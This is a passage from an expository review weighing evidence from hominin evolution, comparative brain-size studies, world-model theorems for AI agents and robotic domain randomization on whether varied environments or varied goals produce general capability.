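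Potts and Faith then compared the timetable with the history of the hominins, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees. Eight of the nine East African hominin species first appear in the fossil record during one of the eight long stages. When the researchers scattered the nine dates at random 5,000 times, eight or more fell within the stages only 119 times, a probability of 0.024. New toolmaking traditions and migrations out of Africa also clustered in these stages, with six of seven inside them (*p* = 0.041). But only four of seven last appearances of species fell within the stages, which is what chance would produce.

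With only nine species, the result depends heavily on each date. The simulations imply that a randomly placed first appearance has a slightly better than even chance of overlapping a long stage. If new fossils moved one of the eight species out of the long stages, the probability of getting a result at least as strong by chance would rise to about one in ten. A first appearance is also only the oldest known fossil, so the species may have arisen earlier. Potts and Faith checked whether fossils survive better from unstable periods and found no sign of it. At Hadar in Ethiopia, for example, only 24 of 114 hominin specimens came from the long high-variability stage, although it covers about half of the time recorded there.

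Where a species lived can show that it was versatile, which its emergence alone cannot. Toolmakers had reached northern China by 1.66 million years ago. At one site there, pollen from the layers around their tools ranges from about 60% grassland and dry-country plants to nearly all woodland. Other members of the genus *Homo* were living in tropical Java at about the same time. *Homo* could evidently live in many kinds of habitat by then, though this doesn't establish that unstable habitats in Africa were the reason. Even earlier, according to *Early Oldowan technology thrived during Pliocene environmental change in the Turkana Basin* (2025), people in northern Kenya made stone tools through major ecological shifts, including the drying of a humid floodplain about 2.8 to 2.7 million years ago.

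The most detailed case for variability selection comes from a later period at Olorgesailie. Potts, Dommain and colleagues (2020), in *Increased ecological resource variability during a critical transition in hominin evolution*, report that the basin's resources were relatively stable until about 400,000 years ago. Movements of the Earth's crust and changes in water supply and vegetation then together made fresh water, grass and tree cover fluctuate increasingly widely. Between 500,000 and 300,000 years ago, Middle Stone Age innovations replaced Acheulean toolmaking, which is known for its large hand axes. Many of the large plant-eating mammals changed too. A later review dates the sharpest rise in variability to between 400,000 and 320,000 years ago.

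The timing is suggestive, but this is one transition in one basin. The tools may have changed as much as 100,000 years before the resources became unstable, and people may have brought the new methods from elsewhere. Climate was also not the only cause of the instability, although variability selection does not depend on whether a drought or an earthquake removes a water supply.

Large swings in climate may also leave an animal's options largely unchanged. *Biomarker δ13C values record consistent savanna vegetation and variable alkalinity* (2025) used traces of leaf wax to reconstruct the vegetation at Olduvai, Tanzania, during part of another of the eight long stages. The lake and the rainfall changed, but the balance between grasses and other plants stayed the same for about 40,000 years, contrary to earlier findings from a nearby outcrop. If the plant foods also stayed the same, these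 wet and dry periods may have required little new behaviour, just as an agent fetching a ball does not need to behave differently when the wallpaper changes.

Other researchers have proposed variations on the hypothesis. *A synthesis of the theories and concepts of early human evolution* (2015) describes one, the "pulsed climate variability" framework, in which short bursts of extreme variability play the main role but the stable periods between them may also have effects.

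### Species turnover and brain size in the fossil record

Cohen, Du and colleagues (2022) ran a much larger test in *Plio-Pleistocene environmental variability in Africa and its implications for mammalian evolution*. They combined 31 environmental records, including pollen, dust and soil chemistry, from 17 locations in and around Africa. They compared these with fossils of more than 350 kinds of plant-eating mammal from 84 East African sites, covering roughly the last 3.5 million years.

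The study accounted for gaps in the fossil record with a method that wildlife biologists use to estimate the size of a population from how often they recapture tagged animals. If a species turns up in one period, is missing from the next and then reappears, it must have been alive throughout. Researchers can use the frequency of such gaps to estimate how many species the record misses and correct estimates of when species arose and died out.

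African environments became more variable over time, with a 400,000-year rhythm that matched changes in Earth's orbit. This supports the climatic half of Potts and Faith's scheme. But Cohen and colleagues found no significant link between variability and the rate at which species arose or died out, even when they allowed for delays of up to 500,000 years. Their 30 correlations averaged −0.09. The link was also not significant in the Turkana Basin alone, the only area with a long enough local record.

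Most of the fossils came from antelopes and their relatives. Hominin fossils are too rare for this method, and Cohen sees no reason why variability should affect only hominins, according to the University of Arizona's *Climatic variability might not drive evolutionary change as much as previously thought*. Herbivores are a reasonable choice for testing one of Potts and Faith's claims, that unstable habitats split populations into isolated groups and so speed up both speciation and extinction.

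The original hypothesis, however, concerned changes within a lineage, and Potts noted in 1998 that adaptation may be only loosely connected to speciation. An antelope that evolves to live on leaves as well as grass becomes more versatile without changing the number of species. Its flexibility might save it from extinction, which would reduce turnover. The rate of turnover could therefore stay level whether or not instability makes animals versatile. A more direct test would compare the diets and habitats of each lineage before and after unstable periods. Cohen and colleagues also had to divide time into blocks of 250,000 years, about the length of Potts and Faith's long stages, so a single block could mix an unstable stage with the calmer times around it.

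Cohen has not ruled out an effect on humans. He co-authored *Pleistocene climate variability in eastern Africa influenced hominin evolution* (Foerster, Asrat and colleagues, 2022), which appeared five months later and supports the link its title describes.

In *Different environmental variables predict body and brain size evolution in Homo*, Will, Krapp and colleagues (2021) gathered 166 estimates of brain size from human fossils of the last million years and divided them into Neanderthals, *Homo sapiens* and an earlier group. For each fossil, they used a climate model to reconstruct conditions at that place and time, including how much annual rainfall had varied over 10,000 years. Brains tended to be larger where rainfall had been steadier, which is the opposite of what we would expect if variability selected for large brains. They suggest that when food was unreliable over many millennia,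 populations whose brains needed too much energy died out.

This is only weak evidence against variability selection. Rainfall variability explained only about 5% of the differences in brain size, while which of the three groups a fossil belonged to explained 47%. Will and colleagues also tested their method on artificial data and found that it had little power to detect effects of long-term variability. Its failure to find an effect of variable temperature, for example, is therefore weak evidence that there was none. When a weak test does find an effect, it is also likely to overestimate it. The 10,000-year window covers only half of a typical wet-dry cycle, and the fossils come from the last million years, whereas Potts's hypothesis was mainly about the four million years before that.

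Ben-Dor and Barkai (2026), in *Through Time and Across Traits*, object that human brain size, technology and range did not rise and fall with Potts and Faith's alternating stages of high and low variability. In the best series of skulls, brain size was stable from 3.2 to 2 million years ago, then grew in phases separated by a plateau. They argue that a climate swinging back and forth might favour flexibility but does not explain two million years of change in one direction.

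A defender of Potts could reply that an ability gained in an unstable period need not disappear in a calm one. Whether it does should depend on how much of a burden it is to keep. Parter and colleagues' circuits lost their adaptability when keeping it carried even a slight penalty, and a large brain uses a lot of energy, so something must have preserved the gains. Ben-Dor and Barkai think Potts implicitly relies on culture, which can preserve useful knowledge when nobody urgently needs it.

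Critics of variability selection also object that every African mammal lived through the same climate, yet no other lineage changed as hominins did. Potts answers that hominins already had unusual traits, such as walking upright and a varied diet, but this shifts much of the explanation from the climate to those traits. A second objection is that variability selection doesn't explain where the energy for a larger brain came from.

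Ben-Dor and Barkai propose a rival hypothesis, that hominins hunted the largest animals until these became scarce and then had to pursue smaller, faster prey, which required better weapons, more planning and wider travel. In their account, each improvement in hunting made hunting harder for the next generation. They judge the competing explanations by criteria they devised themselves, and they concede that their own explanation does not fully meet the one requiring that the cause be measured independently. Their timing objection still applies if they are wrong about prey. If they are right, the environment mattered because it kept getting more difficult, not because it fluctuated.

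### Brains in birds and frogs

Humans are a single case, so biologists have looked for the same relationship across many living species. They have two main hypotheses. According to the cognitive buffer hypothesis, large brains evolved because they help animals change their behaviour when conditions change, for instance by finding a new food when the usual one runs out. According to the expensive brain hypothesis, brains use so much energy that a larger one can evolve only if the animal obtains more energy or uses less on something else, such as digestion, movement, growth or reproduction. Variable habitats often have seasons when food is scarce, which may favour a smaller brain.

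Seasonal variability could favor larger brains in some species and smaller brains in others. If a larger brain uses 10 extra units of energy a day, it benefits a bird in winter if it helps the bird find food containing more than 10 extra units a day. A hibernating animal finds no food, but its brain still needs energy.

Sayol, Maspons and colleagues (2016), in *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds*, tested the cognitive buffer hypothesis on 1,217 bird species. They measured brain volume by filling 4,744 museum skulls with lead shot, and used 15 years of satellite images to estimate how much plant growth varied within each species' range. Among birds that stay in one region all year, those in places where plant growth varied more, either between seasons or between years, had larger brains for their body size. Migratory birds, which avoid the winter shortage by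 leaving, showed no such relationship, and those that travelled furthest had the smallest brains.

The relationship is reliable but weak. Body size accounts for most of the differences in brain volume, and environmental variation accounts for only 4%, though this rises in some groups, up to 44% in owls and their close relatives. The direction of cause is also uncertain. Reconstructions of the birds' family tree are consistent with brains growing after species moved into seasonal regions, but Sayol and colleagues could not rule out that only large-brained birds managed to settle there. Seasons and bad years are also changes within a lifetime or a few generations, so the bird evidence is closer to the seasonal hypothesis that Potts rejected for humans than to his own.

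Fristoe and Botero (2019), in *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats*, compared 1,280 resident bird species across six types of climate. In most climates, relative brain size followed a bell curve. In the coldest and least predictable regions, large-brained and small-brained species were both more common than expected by chance, with almost none in between, a pattern that an average would hide. Migratory species that breed in the same regions followed the usual bell curve, so the split probably has to do with surviving the winter.

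The large-brained birds survive the winter by behaving flexibly. Some store food, while others forage in groups or change how they search. Small-brained birds such as grouse eat buds, twigs and conifer needles, which are plentiful even in deep snow but require a large gut that takes a lot of energy to maintain. They also have large bodies that withstand cold and hunger, and they produce many young, so their numbers recover after a bad winter. A variable habitat can therefore favor either flexible behavior or physical toughness. Fristoe and Botero found that the large-brained strategy was more common, but the grouse are hard to explain with a theory in which variability reliably produces intelligence.

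Luo, Zhong and colleagues (2017) found the opposite relationship in frogs. In *Seasonality and brain size are negatively associated in frogs*, they studied 171 males from 30 species in the Hengduan Mountains of China. Species from places with more variable temperatures had smaller brains for their size. Variation in rainfall and the length of the dry season had no clear relationship with brain size. The temperature result only just reached statistical significance in the simplest analysis (*p* = 0.048), and the researchers sampled each species at a single site, so the evidence is much weaker than for birds.

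Luo and colleagues favour an explanation based on energy. A gram of frog brain uses about as much energy as a gram of bird or mammal brain, but a cold-blooded animal's whole body uses less than a tenth as much as a warm-blooded one's. The brain therefore uses a larger share of the frog's energy. Frogs in variable climates also hibernate for longer, which gives them less time to replace the energy their brains use. The evidence from primates is mixed. Among lemurs and their relatives, species in more seasonal habitats tend to have smaller brains, but some evidence from the same group supports the cognitive buffer hypothesis.

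### Social groups and culture

Since climate accounts for so little of the variation in brain size, other causes must be important. The social brain hypothesis holds that primates evolved large brains to keep track of relationships in large groups. An individual has to remember who is allied with whom, who returned a favour and who is likely to cheat. Larger brains make larger groups possible, which place greater demands on the brain. This feedback could keep brains growing even if the climate did not change.

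The cultural brain hypothesis explains brain size mainly by the knowledge that animals learn from one another. An animal whose companions know useful things benefits from a brain that can acquire and store that knowledge. As brains improve, the group accumulates more knowledge for its members to learn. A long childhood also becomes more valuable because it leaves time for learning. Will and colleagues note that human technology began to change faster about 300,000 years ago, and they consider social competition, diet and culture promising explanations for what their climate data could not account for.

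Neither hypothesis is easy to test on fossils. Ben-Dor and Barkai point out that researchers often estimate the size of ancient social groups from brain measurements, which makes it circular to explain brain size by group size. They also argue that culture has no built-in direction, since a population can lose knowledge as well as gain it. In birds, Sayol and colleagues found no link between brain size and mating system, nesting in colonies or foraging in groups. But earlier bird studies had found links with social life, and Sayol and colleagues concede that their three measures may not capture what makes social life demanding.

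Social life is hard to classify as either environmental variability or breadth of objectives because it involves both. Companions are a particularly changeable part of an individual's environment, since they learn and respond to what the individual does. They also give the individual more to do, such as making alliances, spotting deception and teaching the young. Culture is hard to classify for the same reason. A child in a group that makes spears, traps and clothing has more skills to master than one in a group that makes only stone flakes, even if both live in the same valley.

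### One objective, many skills

Natural selection favours only one outcome, leaving descendants, but a hominin could not achieve it with a single skill. It had to find water and several kinds of food, escape predators, keep warm, get along with its companions, attract a mate and keep its children alive for years. Human evolution is therefore not proof that a narrow objective is enough in a changing environment.

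The chances of meeting these requirements multiply. Suppose an individual must pass five separate tests to reproduce and has a 90% chance of passing each. Its overall chance is about 59%. If its chance on one test falls to 10%, the overall chance drops to about 7%, and perfect performance on the other four would raise it only to 10%. Selection acts on the overall result, but a serious weakness in any contributing skill greatly reduces that result. In this respect, reproducing is more like meeting a large set of objectives than like winning at chess.

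Ben-Dor and Barkai list a variety of traits that changed in human evolution: brain size, several aspects of toolmaking, the distance people travelled, the timing of growth and reproduction, and cooperation. Potts similarly attributes human adaptability to brains that process many kinds of information, teeth and tools that open up many kinds of food, and companions who help when survival is at risk.

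The number of skills a species needs to reproduce depends on how it lives. Grouse, like humans, have reproduction as their ultimate objective, and they live in some of the most variable habitats on Earth. But they can digest pine needles, so they have less need to be inventive about food. Human ancestors depended on foods that were harder to obtain and on companions who were harder to understand. Because they faced changing habitats and a wide range of demands at the same time, their history cannot show the effect of either alone.

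## What an agent must learn to cope with shifts or with many goals

A mathematical model can hold the environment fixed while varying the objectives, or the reverse, which the history of a species does not allow. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved a theorem for each case, one about an agent with a single objective in a changing environment and the other about an agent with many goals in a fixed one. In both cases, an agent that performs well enough must have learned a model of how its environment works.

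Both theorems measure performance by regret, the amount by which an agent falls short of the best possible policy. If the best policy earns 0.90 on average and the agent earns 0.85, the agent's regret is 0.05. The theorems assume a limit on regret in every situation they cover, so an agent cannot make up for failing in one by excelling in another.

### One objective in shifting surroundings

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, keep the objective fixed and change the process that generates the agent's circumstances. A causal model of that process is a graph with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, and the probability of each variable's values given its causes. Such a model can predict the result of an intervention, which correlations alone cannot. For example, flooded roads are a sign of heavy rain, but flooding a road with a fire hose does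 not make it rain.

In this theorem, a shift is an intervention on the environment. It can set a variable to a certain value or transform its existing value, such as by moving an object two metres to the left. A shift can also be a mixture, in which one intervention happens with probability *q* and another with probability 1 − *q*. The agent knows which shift has occurred but gets no further training. Knowing the shift makes its task easier, so it would need at least the same knowledge if it had to detect the shift itself.

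Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent's regret is at most δ under every mixture of shifts, its choices determine an approximate causal model of all the variables that affect its reward, directly or indirectly. The model is exact if δ is 0. For small δ, the errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and the model may leave out weak causal links.

The theorem rests on two main assumptions. The first is that the agent's decision does not influence the environment, just as a forecaster's guess does not influence the weather. The second is that no single policy is best in all surroundings, which excludes tasks like fetching the red ball in rooms that differ only in their wallpaper. Even under these assumptions, the theorem does not cover a few environments with exact coincidences, such as a variable that changes how widely rewards vary but never their average. The first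 assumption excludes most of reinforcement learning, where actions change the world. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents that act on their environment, such as a robot that moves around a factory and uses tools.

The proof reconstructs the model from the points at which the agent's choice switches. Imagine an agent that has to guess whether a road is flooded, earning 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Heavy rain floods the road with probability *p*, which we want to discover from the agent's guesses. We tell the agent that we will force heavy rain with probability *q* and otherwise force the road to be dry. The chance of a flood is then *qp*, so the best guess changes from "dry" to "flooded" when *qp* passes ½. If we raise *q* gradually and the agent switches at 0.625, then

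*p* = 1 / (2 × 0.625) = 0.8

The same method gives the chance of a flood when we force the weather to be fine. If that is 0.1, rain must be a cause of flooding, because changing the rain changed the chance of a flood. If the chance of a flood is 0.31 when we leave the weather alone, the chance of heavy rain must be 0.3, since 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. The full proof continues to the causes of rain, and to their causes, until it covers everything upstream of the reward. Richens and Everitt also tried the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables, and found that it could recover causal models from agents' choices.

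They also prove the converse, that a causal model is enough to work out a good policy for any objective that depends on the modelled variables. The flood agent was rewarded only for guessing floods, but the model implicit in its guesses could also guide an umbrella seller. This is the best theoretical support for the environment claim, because an agent with one objective and enough shifts gains knowledge that is useful for other objectives. But the model would not help with train timetables if these never affected the agent's reward.

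### Many goals in one world

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment fixed and vary the goals. Here the agent's knowledge is a transition model, an estimate of the probability *P* that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The environment has a finite number of states, its rules never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees which state it is in and does not choose its actions at random.

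A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching the workshop and then switching on the light, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth *n* is the number of steps in the longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Anyone who can observe how such an agent responds to different goals can then calculate an estimate *P̂* of each transition probability, with

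|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For a transition with a probability of 0.7 and an agent with a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most about 0.07 at a depth of 101 and 0.007 at a depth of 10,001. Even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model if it meets the standard for long enough goals. But the limit is loose for rare events, because an error of 0.01 is as large as the probability itself for a transition that happens 1% of the time.

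A door that is either open or shut illustrates the proof. Pushing the door when it is shut opens it with probability 0.7, and pulling it when it is open shuts it. An experimenter who does not know the 0.7 starts with the door open and sets a goal that the agent can achieve in two ways. If the agent pushes first, the door must open on at most *k* of the next 10 pushes made while it is shut. If the agent pulls first, the door must open on more than *k* of them. The agent cannot control how many pushes succeed, so its first action reveals which result it treats as more likely.

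When *k* is 6, the chance of at most six openings is 35%, so the agent should begin with a pull. When *k* is 7, the chance of at most seven is 62%, so it should begin with a push. The switch at seven out of 10 gives an estimate of 0.7. An agent with a failure rate of 10% has to switch at the same point, because at both values of *k* the better option is more than one and a half times as likely to succeed as the worse one. Accuracy depends on depth because more pushes would give a finer estimate but also make the goal deeper.

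In both the flood and door examples, the experimenter adjusts a number until the agent's choice switches. The number describes the world in the flood example and the goal in the door example.

Depth matters because one-step goals reveal much less than longer ones. Richens and colleagues prove that an optimal agent concerned only with the next step need not learn the transition probabilities. If its goal is to have the door open at the next step, it only has to know which action is more likely to open it. If it pushes, the experimenter learns only that pushing is at least as good as pulling. Both might work 1% of the time or 99%. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about one-step goals under a weaker assumption, which limits the agent's average regret rather than its worst-case regret.

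This is a problem for any version of the objective claim that only counts goals. A world with 20 states has about a million different sets of acceptable next states, and each set is a goal. An agent could be optimal for all of them without knowing how likely any transition is. The proof for longer goals, by contrast, needs only about as many goals per transition as there are attempts.

Richens and colleagues tested their method in a random world with 20 states and five actions, using agents trained on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour. At a goal depth of 50, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the method worked even though the theorem's assumption did not hold. But the researchers built these agents to learn an explicit model and plan with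 it. The experiment therefore shows that an outsider can recover such a model from behaviour, but it does not show that agents will acquire one if they aren't built to.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot see the whole state, provided their failure rate is below one half. For agents that do not act at random, the proof needs only goals that offer a choice between two sequences. The result for hidden states depends on how the experimenter phrases the goals. If a goal refers to the true state of the world, the agent may achieve it without being able to tell that it has. If goals refer only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent does not need to know the underlying world, and in the extreme case where every state looks the same, there is nothing to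 learn. Cifuentes also notes that the theorem could fail if agents had to achieve their goals quickly, because the proof gives them unlimited time.

### Why shifts can require more knowledge

Richens and colleagues compare the two theorems and conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in one environment. For example, pressing a button might turn on a lamp and a bell at the same moment. A transition model that includes this fact is enough to plan any sequence of goals involving the button. But it does not show whether the bell's power runs through the lamp, so an agent that must adapt to the lamp's removal needs the causal model to predict whether the bell will still ring.

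This favours environment variation over objective breadth, but the comparison uses an agent that can cope with every mixture of shifts to every relevant variable. Few real training programmes include anything close to that range of shifts. Changing the lighting and floor tiles around a robot alters only a few variables, some of which may not affect its best action. Richens and Everitt expect that agents able to cope with fewer shifts must still have some causal knowledge, though less than a complete model.

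### Memory when the context is hidden

Agents in both theorems receive a description of the shift or the goal. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) study the harder case in which the agent can see the goal but not the rules of the world. It has to infer the rules from its own experience and remember what it has inferred. Trained agents face the same situation when they have to adapt to unknown physics.

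Their main theorem concerns a state that good policies are likely to pass through in two different worlds, and in which the worlds require different actions for the same goal. If the agent has the same memory in both, it will act the same way in both and go wrong in at least one. Let ε be the most the agent falls short of optimal, *g* the cost of a wrong action at that state, ρ the smallest chance that a near-optimal policy gets there, and γ the factor by which rewards lose value with each step of delay. If the agent arrives after *t* steps in one world and *t*′ in the other, its memories must differ by at least

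1 − ε / (ργ^*t* *g*) − ε / (ργ^*t*′ *g*)

on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means that they never overlap. If the agent always reaches the state, falls short by at most 0.02, and would lose 0.5 by acting wrongly, with delay reducing rewards by 10% in both worlds, the difference must be at least 0.91. Worlds whose rules differ without changing the best actions place no such demand on memory.

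An agent can remember which world it is in without remembering how that world works. If two worlds differ only in whether the controls are reversed, one bit is enough to choose correctly. To show that the agent's memory contains a transition model, Yamin and colleagues therefore have to assume that the memory is also sufficient to predict the value of extra goals that test what each action will do next. With a rich enough set of these goals, an outsider can decode the local transition probabilities from the agent's memory.

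ForkWorld, a corridor that ends in a fork, illustrates the results. The agent knows whether to take the upper or lower arm, but in one of the two worlds the "up" and "down" controls are reversed. An agent that picked an arm at random would succeed half the time. Networks without memory succeeded only 19% of the time, because training pushed them towards opposite actions at the fork and many ended up wavering between the two. Networks that saw the last few steps reached 88%, and recurrent networks, which carry a summary of the past from step to step, reached 75% to 78%.

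The researchers then tried to predict from each network's internal activity which world the agent was in. This was impossible when the agent first reached the fork, because nothing in the corridor distinguishes the two worlds. After an agent with memory had entered an arm and come back, the prediction was right at least 97% of the time, compared with 50% for agents without memory. No agent in ForkWorld can meet the theorem's standard in both worlds, because an agent that knew the controls from the start would never take a wrong turn. The experiment is therefore better evidence that memory helps with this task than that the theorem's numerical limit is right.

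It also shows that an agent can have the necessary information and still fail. Recurrent networks succeeded only 78% of the time even when given the identity of their world, while simpler networks given the same information always succeeded.

### From a world model to general capability

Even a successful agent may not use a world model the way a person would. The Alignment Forum post *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* objects that the theorem is about behaviour, whereas "world model" suggests a distinct part inside the agent. An outsider can reconstruct the causal model by asking the agent the right questions, but this does not show that the agent uses anything like it. Richens and colleagues accept the same limit on their own theorem, which shows that a policy encodes a transition model but not that the agent plans with it.

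An agent can also have a model without being able to use it well. The rules of chess are a perfect transition model of the board, and a beginner can learn them in an afternoon without becoming a good player. Both DeepMind papers suggest that world models could explain how agents come to succeed at tasks outside their training, but working out a good policy from a model may take far more computation than an agent has. The model also covers only the world in which the agent was competent, so a model of how doors work doesn't guarantee that the agent can trade shares.

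Richens and colleagues suggest that their theorem might also make some explanations of animal intelligence unnecessary, such as uncertain food supplies or complex social lives. If a mistake could be fatal, an animal would have to get simple either-or navigation problems right at the first attempt, which would require a world model even in a stable habitat. This is a good argument that variability is not strictly necessary, though it does not show that any lineage faced this pressure.

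The theorems also don't show that training will produce the agents they describe. Richens and Everitt point out that an incentive to learn a causal model is useless if the training data lack the information needed to identify one. An agent with daily records of rain and floods can learn that the two go together, but without further assumptions the same records fit a world in which floods cause rain. More years of ordinary weather would not settle the question, but a few days on which someone flooded the road with a hose could.

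## One task in randomised surroundings

In a simulator, researchers can flood the road or change its slope and surface before every episode while the agent's task stays the same. A simulated robot can practise for the equivalent of centuries without breaking anything, but no simulator matches reality exactly. Roboticists began varying their simulators because a policy that relies on one particular friction or lighting may fail on a real machine. In domain randomization, the simulator draws such properties at random for each episode, so the agent has to cope with many values of each. This makes domain randomization the most direct test of whether a narrow objective in varied surroundings produces general capability.

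### Learning from crude simulated images

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, used domain randomisation to teach neural networks to locate an object on a table from a single camera image. Their training images were crude computer graphics with random colours or patterns on the table, floor, robot and objects. The lights, the camera and up to 10 irrelevant objects also varied. They hoped that with enough variety in the simulation, the network would handle real images as just another variation.

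On 480 real photographs, the networks' estimates of an object's position were off by about 1.5 cm on average. Most of the networks had first been trained on a standard collection of real photographs, but those trained only on simulated images did nearly as well if they had enough of them. A robot guided by two of the most accurate networks picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. Ordinary motion-planning software moved its arm, so the networks only had to locate the object.

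The type of variety mattered. When Tobin and colleagues left the irrelevant objects out of the training images, the error rose only from 1.3 to 1.5 cm on an uncluttered table, but from 1.8 to 7.2 cm on a cluttered one. Accuracy also fell sharply when the training images had fewer than 1,000 different textures.

*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) explains why this works. An image depends on relevant factors, such as the object's position, and irrelevant ones, such as its texture. If the simulator draws the texture independently of the position, the texture doesn't help predict the right answer. Training then encourages the network to ignore texture, which makes it robust to changes in texture.

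### Automatic domain randomization and the robot hand

A robot can't ignore friction or weight in this way, because they affect what it should do. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, randomised physics as well as appearance. Working at OpenAI, they trained a policy entirely in simulation to manipulate a Rubik's Cube with a five-fingered robot hand. Their earlier work with the hand had required months of adjusting the random ranges manually, so they devised an algorithm, automatic domain randomization, that sets the ranges during training:

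1. Each property, such as the size of the cube or the strength of gravity, has a range. At first the range contains a single value, based on measurements of the real robot.
2. The algorithm picks one property at random and sets it to the top or bottom of its range. It draws the other properties from within their ranges.
3. The policy attempts the task under these conditions, and the algorithm records how well it did at that end of that range.
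4. Once it has enough results, the algorithm averages them. If the average reaches an upper threshold, it widens the range at that end by a small step. If the average falls to a lower threshold, it narrows the range there.

For example, if gravity ranges from 9.5 to 10.1 metres per second squared and the policy does well at 10.1, the top of the range might move to 10.2. Between these tests, the policy trains on conditions drawn from all the current ranges. By the end of training, gravity ranged from 6 to 14 and the cube's width from 4.9 to 6.6 cm. Other researchers have since extended this idea by generating whole worlds matched to the learner's ability.

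The fairest test of the algorithm used a simpler task, turning a block to a series of target positions. Akkaya and colleagues trained one policy with manually chosen ranges and another with automatic ones, each for two weeks and with otherwise the same settings. In simulation the two did about equally well, averaging 42.5 and 40.5 successes in a row out of a possible 50. On the real hand, the policy with manual ranges averaged 2.7 and the one with automatic ranges averaged 13.3. The automatic ranges were wider, but they also grew gradually, so this comparison does not show how much each difference contributed.

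For the Rubik's Cube, the researchers gave the hand a solved cube and had it apply a fixed scramble, which is as hard as solving a scrambled one. The scramble took 43 steps, made up of 26 quarter turns of a face and 17 flips of the whole cube. They tried each policy 10 times on the real hand and let a trial continue to 50 steps if nothing went wrong.

| Policy | Average steps completed | Completed half the scramble | Completed the full scramble |
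|---|---|---|---|
| Manual ranges, two weeks of training | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, several months | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| Same policy, without sensors in the cube | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

To compare the variety of conditions, the researchers averaged the logarithms of the widths of the ranges:

*H* = (1/*d*) Σ log(upper limit − lower limit)

Here *d* is the number of properties. By this measure, the best policy's ranges were nearly three times as wide as the widest that the manually randomised policy could handle. But the best policy also had far more computing power and months of improvements to its network and simulator, so wider ranges alone achieved less than the table suggests.

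The Kociemba solver, a standard program that people had written to solve the puzzle, planned the sequence of moves, and the policy carried them out one at a time. The policy had practised reaching many target positions, all by flipping the cube or turning its top face. Months of varied simulation therefore produced dexterity with one object.

### Learning within an episode

There is good evidence that the hand's policy adapted as it ran. The policy was a recurrent network, so it had a memory. In 10,000 simulated trials, its first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which took about four seconds. When the researchers erased its memory partway through a trial, its next flip was slow again. Changing the physics partway through also made it slower and more likely to fail, but it then recovered. It partly adjusted even when they disabled one of the hand's joints.

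Akkaya and colleagues then tried to predict the physical conditions from the network's internal activity. At the start of an episode, their predictions of whether the cube was larger or smaller than average were little better than chance. After a few seconds of handling, they were right more than 80% of the time. For the cube's mass, accuracy stayed between 50% and 60%, perhaps because mass makes less difference to how the hand should turn a face. If so, the information the network kept was mostly what it needed for control, which Gu and colleagues call control sufficiency, as distinct from observation sufficiency.

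The researchers call this meta-learning, by which they mean here learning about the physics of the current environment, so it is adaptation within a task family. They also put a rubber glove on the real hand, tied some of its fingers together and prodded the cube with a toy giraffe. The hand still managed several turns and flips, which suggests robustness to conditions it had never encountered, although they did not measure success rates. The hand had the same kind of task in all of these tests.

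### When randomisation makes policies worse

Wider ranges are not always better. Suppose a robot can either stride or shuffle, and can't tell dry floors from icy ones. On a dry floor, striding earns 10 and shuffling earns 6. On ice, striding ends in a fall and earns −20, while shuffling earns 4. If 10% of the training floors are icy, the robot averages 7 by striding and 5.8 by shuffling, so it should stride. If 20% are icy, it averages 4 by striding and 5.6 by shuffling, so it should shuffle everywhere, even though it may only ever be used on dry floors, where striding earns more.

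Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, describe the policies produced by excessive randomisation as overly conservative. These policies resemble the conservative bet-hedgers of evolutionary biology. Memory can reduce the performance lost to caution, since a robot that detects its foot slipping can start shuffling only when it needs to. But memory doesn't help if the robot falls the first time it slips.

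Training can also fail altogether. Akkaya and colleagues trained new policies on ranges that were wide from the start, and found that policies learned more slowly when the ranges were wider. They suspect that if the task were hard enough and the ranges wide enough, an untrained policy would succeed too rarely to learn anything. Some conditions may also be impossible to handle. If a cart's motor is too weak to hold it on a steep slope, a policy learns nothing useful from practising there.

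Tiboni and colleagues therefore treat the choice of ranges as a constrained problem. Their method seeks the most varied distribution of conditions, ν, for which the policy still succeeds often enough:

maximise *H*(ν) subject to P(success) ≥ α

The method changes the distribution a little at a time and backtracks if the success rate drops below α. It estimates the success rate from ordinary training episodes, so it needs fewer episodes than OpenAI's algorithm, which runs many of its episodes at the edges of the ranges. A robot arm trained this way could push a real box without being told its weight or centre of mass. The trade-off remains, though. A policy with a lower α fails more often in training but may generalise better, because it trains under more varied conditions.

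Randomisation also depends on what the researchers already know. According to *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), they usually begin by calibrating the simulator against the real system, so that the random versions vary around real conditions. They also choose which properties to vary. Success on a real robot is therefore partly due to the researchers correctly guessing how the real world would differ from the simulation.

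### How many levels an agent needs

Video games make it easier to count environments. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids obstacles and monsters, and collects a coin at the far right. The coin is the only reward. Random seeds provide a practically unlimited supply of levels.

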